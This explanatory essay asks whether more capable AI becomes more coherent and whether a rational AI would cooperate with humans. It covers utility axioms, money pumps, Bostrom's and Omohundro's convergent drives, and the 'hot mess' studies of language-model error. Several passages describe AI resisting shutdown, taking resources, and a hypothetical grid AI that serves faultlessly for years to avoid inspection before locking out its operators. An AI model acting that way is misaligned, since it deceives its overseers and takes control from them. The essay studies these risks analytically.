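# Whether a highly capable AI will be more rational and coherent, and whether rationality favours cooperation with humans

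## The two questions and the terms they use

Much of the theory of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) treats a capable system as a rational agent, meaning something that has goals and chooses the available action it expects to serve them best. The idea took its modern form in 1940s economics, where it described people and firms. AI researchers adopted it, and some now use it to predict how a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field, would treat humans.

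Such predictions depend on two questions that people often treat as one. The first is whether a more capable AI will be more coherent, where coherence is the degree to which an agent's choices fit one consistent set of goals. A system might solve very hard problems and still pursue different goals from one day to the next. The second is whether a coherent, rational AI would keep humans alive and cooperate with them, for example by trading with them or honouring agreements. Someone can answer yes to the first and no to the second, and most of the alarm about superintelligence comes from people who give roughly those answers.

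### Preferences, utility and a small gamble

The usual standard for coherence starts from an agent's preferences. An agent prefers A to B if it would choose A when it could have either. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Often the agent can't be sure which outcome an action will bring. The action's expected utility is then the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

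Suppose a delivery robot assigns utilities to three outcomes: 100 if the parcel arrives today, 60 if it arrives tomorrow, and 0 if it gets lost. The valley road always brings the parcel tomorrow, so its expected utility is 60. On the mountain road the parcel arrives today half the time and gets lost half the time, which gives 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, so the robot takes the valley road. If the mountain road improves to a 70 per cent chance of success, its expected utility rises to 70 and the robot switches. At exactly 60 per cent the two roads are equally good. The utility of 60 means only that the robot is indifferent between certain arrival tomorrow and a 60 per cent chance of arrival today with a 40 per cent chance of loss. Doubling all three utilities, or adding ten to each, would change none of the robot's choices.

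When do numbers like these exist? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that they exist exactly when the agent's preferences meet four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or finds them exactly equal.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. For the robot, that gamble is the mountain road at 60 per cent. An agent that would accept no chance whatever of a human death, for any gain however large, breaks this axiom.
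- Independence: mixing two options with the same third prospect, at the same probability, leaves their ranking as it was. If the depot will toss a coin and cancel the delivery on heads, a robot that prefers the valley road should still plan for the valley road.

An agent that satisfies all four axioms acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. It need not contain a table of numbers or feel a desire for anything. The theorem also puts no limit on what the agent cares about. Both a thief and a relief worker who ranks outcomes by lives saved can satisfy the axioms. The theorem does not establish whether any actual system satisfies them, and people often violate independence in laboratory experiments.

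Philosophers also dispute the axioms as standards of rationality, especially completeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality constrains only the judgements an agent has, and doesn't require a judgement about every pair of options. Most decision theorists require only that the gaps in an agent's preferences could be filled without violating transitivity or any other requirement. For the probabilities, von Neumann and Morgenstern used objective chances, like those of a fair die, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that the formalism works equally well with an agent's own degrees of belief. If the probabilities are degrees of belief, a coherent agent needs orderly beliefs as well as orderly preferences.

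### Good reasoning and good goals

Instrumental rationality is skill at choosing the means that best serve one's goals, whatever those goals are. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) distinguishes this skill from the rationality of the goals themselves, using an example from Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but argues that the man could still predict, plan and match means to ends flawlessly, and that this skill determines how much effect an agent can have on the world. He therefore uses "intelligence" to mean roughly this skill and sets aside the richer senses of "rational".

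Using that definition, Bostrom states the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can, in principle, be combined with almost any final goal (one the agent pursues for its own sake). A superintelligence could care about human welfare or only about calculating the decimals of pi, and Bostrom suspects the second kind would be easier to build. He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

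The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones engineers will probably build, and Bostrom says it doesn't make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, beginning with the claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. Some philosophers reply that sufficient reasoning leads to moral goals. Bostrom's definition of intelligence partly answers them, because it covers only skill at choosing means to ends. Even if a *fully* rational agent would grasp moral facts and act on them, a machine could lack whatever faculty that requires and still be superb at choosing means to its ends.

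Bostrom's second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some of a superintelligence's behaviour is predictable even if its goals can vary this freely. Agents with very different final goals will tend to seek some of the same means, because those means help with nearly any goal. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Even an agent with a modest goal may keep seeking resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could, after making them, use more resources to check that there really are 32, and then to check the checks, so long as using them has no downside and it has nothing better to do. Retellings of the argument tend to omit Bostrom's qualification that, for agents facing rivals of similar power, strategic considerations complicate these reasons in ways that nobody yet fully understands.

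### Omohundro's argument from self-improvement

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) put forward an earlier form of the thesis and connected it with coherence. He argued that a system that improves itself will first become more rational and then seek resources. In a March 2008 talk, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), he explained the reasoning using the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

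The robot can change its own software. A faster search algorithm would improve every game it plays afterwards, so it has a strong reason to modify itself. But a botched modification that altered its goal would spoil those games. It therefore has reason to study its own design closely and to write its goal down explicitly, as a utility function, so that later versions pursue the same goal.

Next, the machine looks for its own inconsistencies. Omohundro's example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. He could circle between the three cities forever, paying for each trip without ending up better off by his own standards. Competition in a market or in nature creates pressure to fix such flaws, but only those that rivals are currently exploiting. A machine that inspects its own structure can look for every possible flaw and remove it before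 it is exploited, if the repair doesn't take too many resources. Omohundro expects this process to lead, in the limit, to a rational economic agent that maximises expected utility.

The chess robot then becomes dangerous without any malice. It can't play chess while switched off, so it resists being switched off. More space, time, matter and free energy would help it play more and better chess, so it tries to get them, and its goal doesn't include avoiding harm to whoever had them before. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder among the ways to get resources from others. Omohundro calls the tendencies to resist shutdown and acquire resources "drives", and means only that the system will act on them unless something explicitly counteracts them. His remedy is to build machines with cooperative goals and to surround them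 with laws and enforcement.

Some of these steps are better supported than others. Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that is trying to accomplish some goal, so his argument already assumes a good deal of coherence. It may explain how a goal-directed machine would remove its remaining inconsistencies, but it can't show that a machine without a stable goal would acquire one. He also claims more than von Neumann and Morgenstern proved. Their theorem describes agents that satisfy the axioms, and the claim that other agents must lose resources depends on a separate, contested argument. Bostrom, who accepts most of the picture, remarks that an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker has little to lose from some incoherent beliefs and saves effort by leaving them alone. The step from goals to resources looks stronger to me, but it leads to the alarming conclusion only if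 trade is a poor substitute for theft, which is where the dispute about cooperation begins.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes both sides of the debate over whether rationality favours cooperation. On the cooperative side, Mark Waser argued in 2008 that nearly every agent needs cooperation and trade to achieve its goals, so intelligent systems must become ethical. J. Storrs Hall likewise expected powerful AI systems to behave well because they would gain from trade. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a simple mathematical model of an agent that gathers and spends resources. The agent does trade, but only while trading brings in more than taking the same resources by force or other means. The model therefore supports no general expectation of either peace or war, because the outcome depends on how much the agent would have to spend to use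 force.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists have a standard example of two rational agents who fail to cooperate although both would gain from it. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the puzzle at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker gave it its name and its story about two prisoners, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* recounts. Each player either cooperates or defects, without knowing the other's move. The New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* gives the payoffs in their most familiar numbers, with the row player's points first:

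| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 instead of 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. Defection is better in both cases, so two players who reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

The points stand for everything the players care about, and the result changes if their goals change. Suppose each player valued the other's points exactly as much as its own. Mutual cooperation would then be worth 6 to each of them, a split outcome 5, and mutual defection 2. Each player would now do better by cooperating, whether the other cooperates (6 rather than 5) or defects (5 rather than 2), even though both are only as rational as before. Repeating the game can also change the result, since a player can then reward or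 punish the other's earlier moves.

A prisoner's dilemma also requires that both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. An AI strong enough to do better in open conflict than under any agreement wouldn't be in one with humans.

### Why the questions interact

Coherence helps an agent carry out over time what it set out to do. If an agent has a 99 per cent chance of meeting each of a hundred obligations in an agreement, independently of the rest, it will meet all of them only about 37 per cent of the time. With a 99.9 per cent chance for each, it will meet all of them about 90 per cent of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a plan for seizing power that has a hundred steps, all of which must succeed. More coherence therefore makes the agent a more reliable partner or a more dangerous enemy, depending on its goals and situation.

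Reliability in this sense doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep its word. Bostrom's pi machine, whose goal never changes, cooperates with humans as long as cooperation yields more decimals, and turns on them once it expects more decimals from destroying them. Bostrom also describes how an agent could make its promises credible, by making it a final goal to keep its commitments and letting others verify that it has this goal. Coherence would then favour keeping the agreement, even when breaking it would serve the agent's other goals.

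An imaginary AI that runs a city's electricity grid can illustrate the four combinations.

An AI that allocates a city's electricity could be cooperative but incoherent. It has no aim that conflicts with the city's, but it weighs the hospital against the factories differently from one night to the next, so the hospital loses power during one shortage.

In the incoherent and hostile case, the AI starts to lock the human operators out, abandons the attempt halfway through and adjusts a transformer instead, and leaves a log from which the operators learn what it was doing.

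In the coherent and cooperative case, the AI has agreed to supply the hospital first in every shortage. It does so each time, even when a factory offers ten times the price.

In the coherent and hostile case, the AI seeks sole control of the grid. It supplies everyone without a fault for three years, because a fault would bring inspectors, and meanwhile gains access to the backup generators. Then it locks the operators out. Until then, its service record would look the same as that of the AI that keeps its agreement.

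## The money pump: does avoiding exploitation make an agent coherent?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers agents that satisfy four axioms, but it gives an agent that breaks them no reason to change. Many writers on AI find that reason in the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off than if it had refused them all. If every agent that breaks the axioms is vulnerable to such losses, and capable AI systems eliminate their losses, then all of a capable system's choices would be consistent with maximising expected utility, which is a demanding form of coherence.

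Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap any item for one it prefers. It starts with A.

| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $1 |
| 2 | C | B | $2 |
| 3 | B | A | $3 |

After three trades the agent owns what it began with and is $3 poorer, and the trader can start again. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a human victim, a new professor in 1955 who pays the dean $20 to swap a full professorship at $5,000 for an assistant professorship at $6,000. The dean has a third contract ready to offer.

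An agent that knows the whole sequence of offers in advance can avoid this simple money pump. Suppose the offers end as soon as it refuses a trade. The agent knows it would accept the last trade, because it prefers A to B. If it accepts the second trade, it will therefore end up with A and have paid 3 dollars, whereas if it refuses, it will keep C and have paid only 1 dollar. It prefers C to A, so it will refuse. It still accepts the first trade, because it is willing to pay a dollar for C, but it stops there. Philosophers have therefore designed more elaborate pumps, meant to exploit even agents with this foresight.

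### From wasted money to expected utility

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives the best-known version of the argument from money pumps to expected utility. Its central concept is the dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if the agent could have followed another that left it better off in at least one thing it cares about and worse off in none.

An agent can follow a dominated strategy without having circular preferences. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 1 orange and only 5 apples because she gave 4 apples for each orange she acquired but got only 2 and 3 apples for the oranges she traded away. Yudkowsky claims that if no fixed set of relative values explains someone's trades, some rearrangement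 of those trades would have left them with more of one thing and no less of anything else. Such a set of relative values is a rudimentary utility function.

The same reasoning applies to goods that people dislike pricing. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who cares only about the number of lives he saves. If he spends $1,000,000 on a transplant that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could have saved more lives with the same money. To avoid such mistakes, he must act as if he put a consistent price on a life, even if he finds that repugnant and never thinks of a number.

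Yudkowsky adapts a puzzle about gambles from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but they also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles is the same as the first, except that it is played only if a coin lands tails. Under the independence axiom, the toss shouldn't affect the choice. Yudkowsky turns this mismatch into a money pump. A switch determines which gamble the person will play if the coin lands tails, and it starts on the $1 million gamble. Before the toss, the person pays a penny to set the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands tails, the $1 million becomes a certainty, and the person pays another penny to switch back.

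Yudkowsky concludes that expected utility is the obvious provisional model of a very capable machine. He says his demonstrations are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not proofs, and he points to a result by the statistician Abraham Wald for the theorem itself.

The philosopher Adam Bales disputes this way of predicting AI behaviour in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). According to Harris's summary of the paper, the prediction would work if AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and we can predict what an expected-utility maximiser will do. Bales argues that all three claims are false.

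### What the theorems prove

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) disputes the claim that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation. He reviews the theorems that AI safety writers cite and finds none stating that an agent must either maximise expected utility or be liable to follow dominated strategies.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not involve trades or losses. Neither does a later theorem by Leonard Savage, which derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given. Dutch book arguments do show that if an agent's degrees of belief break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can sell it a set of bets that must lose money. But these arguments constrain only beliefs, so an agent whose degrees of belief obey the rules could still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

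Wald's complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy, which specifies an action for each thing the agent might observe, avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility under some probabilities that give every possible circumstance a nonzero chance. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive. Omohundro claimed in 2007 to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities alone, but in Thornley's view that derivation ignores both completeness and continuity.

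The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah answered Thornley with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price it would pay to move from any possible world to any other, with a negative price meaning that it wants compensation. Suppose also that no round trip costs it money overall. If it would pay to go from X to Y and from Y to Z, it must demand compensation to go from Z back to X, because otherwise it would lose money on the round trip.

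Thornley accepts the proof but points out that it rules out only cycles, whereas expected utility requires much more. Shah had himself noted that assuming the agent has a price for every move introduces completeness. The two eventually agreed on the mathematics but differed on whether earlier writers had made a serious error or merely left an assumption unstated. For predicting an AI system, the assumption itself matters more than that dispute.

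### An agent with gaps in its preferences

Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them, and that adding a small bonus to one option distinguishes the two cases. This challenges the view that completeness is obvious because an agent must choose something and must be indifferent if it has no preference.

Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if a dollar is added to it. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg may not make them prefer it. If it doesn't, they have a gap in their preferences rather than indifference. An agent with even one such gap has incomplete preferences and can't count as an expected-utility maximiser.

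The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents like this in 1997, and Gustafsson later discussed it. Suppose A is the egg, A− is the egg with 1 dollar less, and B is the album. The agent prefers A to A− but does not rank B against either.

1. It holds A, and someone offers B in exchange. It doesn't prefer A to B, so it may accept.
2. It now holds B, and someone offers A−. It doesn't prefer B to A−, so it may accept again.

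It ends up with the egg and a dollar less, when it could have kept the egg and the dollar. But its preferences only allow these trades and don't require them. Thornley therefore proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it turned down. The agent turned down the egg when it took the album, and having the egg with a dollar less is worse than having the egg, so it refuses the second trade and keeps the album. It is no worse off by its own standards, and its preferences are still incomplete.

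Thornley proves that the rule can't force an agent to act against its own preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can work out what it would do at later steps. Suppose it can keep X now or go on to a choice between Y and Z. It will go on only if at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X. The rule could force it to act against its preferences only by forbidding Y, because Y is worse than X, and leaving it with Z, although it prefers Y to Z. But then Z would also be worse than X, by transitivity, so the agent would have kept X.

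An agent with circular preferences gets no such guarantee, so the rule suits it much less well than it suits an agent with gaps in its preferences. In the original pump, the rule would block the second trade because the agent turned down A in the first trade and ranks B below A. The agent would be stuck with C, although it would rather pay another dollar for B.

The rule also causes trouble when something unexpected happens. Suppose the agent trades the egg for the album, a fire destroys the album, and the insurer offers the egg with either 1 or 2 dollars less. Both offers are worse than the egg it gave up, so the rule forbids both. Thornley assumes that the agent knows its future trades, and he attributes losses in other cases to missing knowledge rather than bad preferences. An agent in the real world would need an exception for such accidents.

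Much depends on this one axiom, because, as Thornley points out, Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

### Does the rule make the agent complete after all?

Gustafsson defends the axioms as requirements of rationality, and someone who shares that aim can object to Thornley's rule. An agent that holds the album and is considering A− faces the same two futures whether or not it once owned the egg. If rational choice concerns only the future, the agent's past shouldn't affect its choice, and preferences that permit each step towards a sure loss are defective even if the agent stops in time. This is a serious argument about rationality, but we can't infer much from it about what machines will do. A machine that keeps a list of the options it has turned down can follow the rule and keep its dollar, even if doing so is irrational.

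Another reply is that the rule makes the agent act over time as if its preferences were complete. Suppose the agent has a gap between the egg and the album plus 5 dollars. It keeps the egg when it could have had the album and the 5 dollars, and later it swaps. Having now turned down both options, it will refuse the egg with any less cash and the album with less than 5 dollars. If either option is reduced by a dollar, the agent will choose the other, just as it would if it were indifferent between the original two.

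The agent stops behaving like an indifferent one once someone adds a dollar to the egg. If it holds the album plus 5 dollars and is offered the egg plus 1, an indifferent agent would switch, but this one may keep what it has, because the rule forbids only options worse than those it has refused. It would then have chosen the egg over the album plus 5 dollars, and later the album plus 5 dollars over the egg plus 1. No complete and consistent ranking fits both choices, yet the agent has wasted nothing. The rule settles some of the comparisons that the agent's preferences left open, but not all of them.

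The case for completeness is stronger when outcomes depend on chance. Imagine a city-planning system that cares about clean air and jobs, and prefers one option to another only when it expects the option to do better on both. A coin toss will decide whether it is offered a park, which adds 3 points for air and subtracts 1 for jobs, or a factory, which adds 3 for jobs and subtracts 1 for air. After the toss, neither the project nor doing nothing is better on both counts, so the system has a preferential gap between them and may refuse whichever project it is offered. Before the toss, however, it strictly prefers a plan to accept either project over a plan to refuse both, because accepting has an expected gain of 1 point on each count and refusing gains nothing.

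If the system waits for the coin to land, Thornley's rule doesn't help it, because refusing a project never means taking something worse than what it turned down. To get the gain, it has to commit in advance. It can do so without acting against any preference, which is the merit Thornley claims for his rule. Once committed, it acts as if it traded air for jobs at some fixed rate between 1 to 3 and 3 to 1. More gambles of this kind would narrow that range, and an agent that planned for all of them would come to look as if it had a complete utility function.

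So an agent has some reason to make its preferences complete, but only if it can foresee a wide range of gambles, judges each of its concerns by expected value, and can commit to its future choices. An outsider also couldn't predict which exchange rate between those concerns it would settle on.

### When the repair costs more than the leak

Bales also denies that advanced AI will necessarily avoid exploitation, because avoiding it may cost more than it saves. Bostrom's remark about the clever bookmaker applies to money pumps too: if an agent has a 1 per cent chance of ever meeting the 3-dollar pump, its expected loss is 3 cents, and a repair that costs more than that isn't worth making. The agent may also have a cheaper option than reforming its preferences, such as refusing to deal with strangers who keep offering swaps, or stopping after the first round trip. Either would limit the loss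 without removing the cycle from its preferences.

Thinking also takes time and computing power. An agent can easily avoid cycles by giving every option a score and always taking the highest, since the scores rank the options, but working out those scores can take far more computation. A van with 20 deliveries to make can visit them in about 2.4 billion billion different orders. A planner that searches only some of them may favour one route on Monday and another on Tuesday just because its search began in a different place. If another hour of searching would cost more than it saved in fuel, a sensible planner accepts the inconsistency.

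Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems. He argues that if a superintelligence can't spare the computation to remove an inconsistency, humans are unlikely to be able to spot it, so the machine will look coherent to them. This may well be right about money pumps that humans could design. It is a weaker basis for prediction, because an inconsistency nobody can see may still determine what the machine does next. The argument also does not apply to systems whose inconsistencies people can find, and researchers try to find them in language models by testing for preference cycles.

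### Any behaviour maximises something

Shah's best-known objection is that even if an AI system does maximise expected utility, we can't infer anything about its behaviour from that alone. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, sets out his reasoning before replying to it. Suppose a creature lies on the ground and twitches. It perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 if it does exactly what it in fact does at each moment, given the entire history of the world so far, and 0 if it does anything else.

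We can defend the agent that lost 3 dollars in the same way. Perhaps it wanted to make three trades and pay for each one. Grace gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She ends up where she started with less money, but nobody thinks the airline has money-pumped her, because she wanted to go to Paris and come back.

The argument from coherence therefore needs an assumption about what the AI cares about. If an agent's preferences can be about whole histories, every agent is coherent, and coherence predicts nothing. Coherence rules out a good deal of behaviour if the preferences are about things like dollars, territory or the number of paperclips, and Omohundro's drives then become plausible. But no theorem about consistent choice can show that an AI will care about such things. In his exchange with Thornley, Shah said that there are plausible arguments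 for expecting goal-directed AI but that they don't come from coherence theorems, and Thornley agreed.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound, but links goals to utility functions that are *useful* for modelling an agent. The twitching creature's utility function doesn't help you predict anything, because you must already know every twitch to write it down. A chess program's utility function, which gives 1 to a win and 0 to a loss, takes one line to write and helps predict moves in positions nobody has seen before. Agents that fit such short descriptions are the ones people call goal-directed. This seems a good account of the difference, but it doesn't show that capable systems will resemble the chess program.

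Grace makes two objections to Shah. The first is that coherence may make some behaviour much more likely even if it rules none out, and likelihood is what matters to someone worried about AI. The second is that an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can invent a utility function for it. Coherence depends on how the agent works inside. She compares two parked cars, each with a couple in it. One couple is enjoying a chat, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument.

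In her example closer to AI, an assistant buys its owner a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It then upgrades to a 7-dollar membership that adds morning classes, and then takes a 1-dollar discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays 6 dollars a week for a membership whose only extra feature, the morning classes, they can't use. The assistant has a reason to change if it really wants its owner to have a good membership and to keep their money, and only weighs the two differently from one offer to the next. Someone could instead say that it wanted exactly this sequence of deals.

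Grace names three ways such a reason could have an effect. The agent may reform itself, it may be made more coherent by its makers or the process that selects it, or it may lose out to more coherent rivals. She expects reform to start from the agent's existing preferences. An agent that trades anything from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a rate of about 12, and is very unlikely to develop a passion for one exact sequence of trades. Because it also stops working against itself, it pursues its existing goals more forcefully.

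She offers this as a guess about most cases and acknowledges its limits. Humans still fall for the Allais puzzle after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, so the pressure can't be overwhelming. She isn't sure that an incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform. She also accepts that the argument may not apply to a system with nothing inside it that works like a preference. Her reply answers the claim that coherence can't matter because every behaviour is coherent under some description, but it doesn't settle how much coherence matters for a given machine. That depends on what made the machine and what it was made to do.

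### Training in place of bettors

Developers train a modern AI system by running it on tasks, scoring the results and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely, not by exposing it to bookmakers who exploit its inconsistencies. This is Grace's second route, with training reforming the system, but training removes only the waste that lowers the score.

Training sometimes penalises the same waste that a money pump would expose. Suppose a coding system gets a limited number of steps to make a program pass its tests. If it makes an edit, undoes it and makes it again, it runs out of steps more often and scores worse. Training will tend to eliminate this loop, even if the system doesn't notice or care about the inconsistency.

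Training can also make an agent easier to money-pump. Suppose an airline trains a booking assistant on customers' ratings of single conversations. A passenger moves a Monday flight to Tuesday. In a second conversation she moves it to Wednesday and gets a meal voucher, and in a third she moves it back to Monday and gets another. The airline has given away two vouchers for a booking that hasn't changed. She gives all three conversations the top rating, so training on those ratings would make the assistant more willing to do the same again, because they don't measure the airline's loss. If the assistant keeps no memory between conversations, it can't follow Thornley's rule either, because it has no record of what it turned down before.

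Gaps in a system's preferences can survive for a similar reason. If two options score the same in training, or if the choice between them never comes up, nothing pushes the system to rank them. Developers might even want a gap. If a system had no preference between being switched off today and being switched off tomorrow, that comparison, at least, would give it no reason to spend effort delaying shutdown.

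The pressure towards coherence should therefore grow as the scored tasks get longer. If developers train a system to run a simulated shop for a year and score it on the final bank balance, every circular deal with a supplier lowers its score. The system will probably become quite consistent about money over the year. Training on that score won't teach it how to rank a customer's privacy against a colleague's convenience, unless one of them affects the balance.

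## The "hot mess" studies: do more capable systems act less consistently?

If training on longer tasks makes AI systems more coherent, the most capable systems should be the most consistent. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein instead suggested that the more intelligent an agent is, the less its behaviour fits any single goal. Humans are more intelligent than other animals, yet they abandon their plans and want incompatible things. If machines follow the same pattern, a superintelligence with the wrong goals might cause accidents but would be bad at carrying out the long plan needed to seize power.

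### A survey from 2023

No accepted measure of intelligence or coherence covers ants, companies and computer programs, so Sohl-Dickstein collected opinions. Four volunteers listed 60 entities, made up of machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six different people ranked them by coherence. They were scientists he knew, most with research experience in both neuroscience and machine learning, and he didn't tell them his hypothesis.

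Higher intelligence went with lower coherence among living creatures, among organisations and among machine-learning models. But at the same judged intelligence, the raters considered the machine-learning models of the day far less coherent than living creatures.

The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. The wording of the question may explain some of this, because it combined three ideas: whether one fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, whether its goals are consistent, and whether it undermines itself. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a 2026 post by RobertM on the discussion forum LessWrong, pointed out that these can diverge. A thermostat fits a single fixed goal better than Google does, because it does only one thing. A company with hundreds of complicated aims might pursue all of them efficiently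 and still rank below the thermostat.

Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and gave reasons for caution. People may see no purpose in behaviour too clever for them to follow, so a crow could look less coherent than a sea anemone only because we understand fewer of its actions. He also noted that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its raw capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it applies coherently. A less coherent agent can therefore be more effective. An agent with a capability of 100 that applies 30 per cent of it gets 30 units of work done, while one with a capability of 10 that applies 80 per cent gets 8 units done. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a reply on LessWrong, likewise argues that a system's influence over its surroundings matters more than its coherence, and treats the survey as weak evidence.

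### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Three years later, Sohl-Dickstein and four co-authors used measurements instead of opinions. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), they gave language models the same tasks many times and examined how the models' mistakes varied. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

The study borrows a standard distinction from statistics. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy has bias. A scale whose readings scatter around the true weight has variance. For a model that attempts one task repeatedly, bias is the distance between its average result and the right one, and variance is the average squared distance between its single results and that average. With squared error, the two add up exactly:

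Error = Bias² + Variance

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

The team adds up the variances across a set of questions and divides by the total error. A model that makes the same mistake every time scores 0, and a model whose mistakes cancel out on average scores 1. The team uses this ratio to measure coherence, but it does not measure whether a model's preferences form a consistent ranking.

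The ratio can rise while a model improves in every respect, as two imaginary models illustrate.

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Model B | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Model B is closer to the right answer on average, and its attempts also vary less. It still counts as far more incoherent than model A because the ratio measures only the make-up of a model's error, not its size. Model B's score of 0.80 is therefore no reason to avoid using it.

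The measure also behaves oddly on a single pass-or-fail task, where it depends only on the failure rate. Suppose a model fails a fraction *p* of its attempts, and count each failure as 1 and each success as 0. The average result is *p* and the target is 0, so the squared bias is *p*². The variance is *p*(1 − *p*). These add up to *p*, so the variance's share is 1 − *p*. A model that fails one attempt in a hundred therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.99, even if it commits the same deliberate act of sabotage each time it fails. Across many tasks, the measure does add information beyond the failure rate, because it distinguishes a model that always fails the same few tasks from one that fails each of them occasionally.

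### What the team tested

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. All are reasoning models, trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They were among the leading models when the team did its research in summer 2025, but much stronger ones have appeared since.

The tasks included multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. In SWE-bench, models had to repair real software, and the team recorded which of each program's tests the repaired code passed. Models also answered questions about safety, such as whether they would accept being disconnected or having their training objectives changed.

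Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the team used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and took three answers with each, so the variance includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as randomness in the model's output. The team also asked the Claude and OpenAI models for a probability for every option, so that an unsure model would not have to guess.

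For these probabilities, the main results use a different measure of error, cross-entropy, which grows as a model gives the right answer less probability. Its bias part compares the right answer with a kind of average of the model's predictions, and its variance part measures how far individual predictions lie from that average. Repeating the analysis with squared error on the probabilities gave the same general pattern.

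### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

The team sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, divided them into equal groups, and calculated error-incoherence for each group. It rose with reasoning length on the science questions and with the number of actions a model took on the software tasks. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding. Results on the safety questions were noisier, and the team left the question sets with no noticeable trend out of its full charts for the multiple-choice versions.

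The team printed an example chosen because its variance was among the highest in the data. In it, Claude Sonnet 4 switches between the two answer options in almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected. The team also asked the safety questions without answer options, converted each answer into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text), and found that longer reasoning generally went with a wider spread of embeddings. That spread isn't error-incoherence, since there is no right answer from which to measure bias. Two answers can also have embeddings that are far apart without expressing different goals.

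Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the whole trend. One commenter on RobertM's post called the result trivial, arguing that harder tasks bring more mistakes and that mistakes are variance. But a hard question can also have one plausible wrong answer that a model chooses every time, which adds bias instead of variance.
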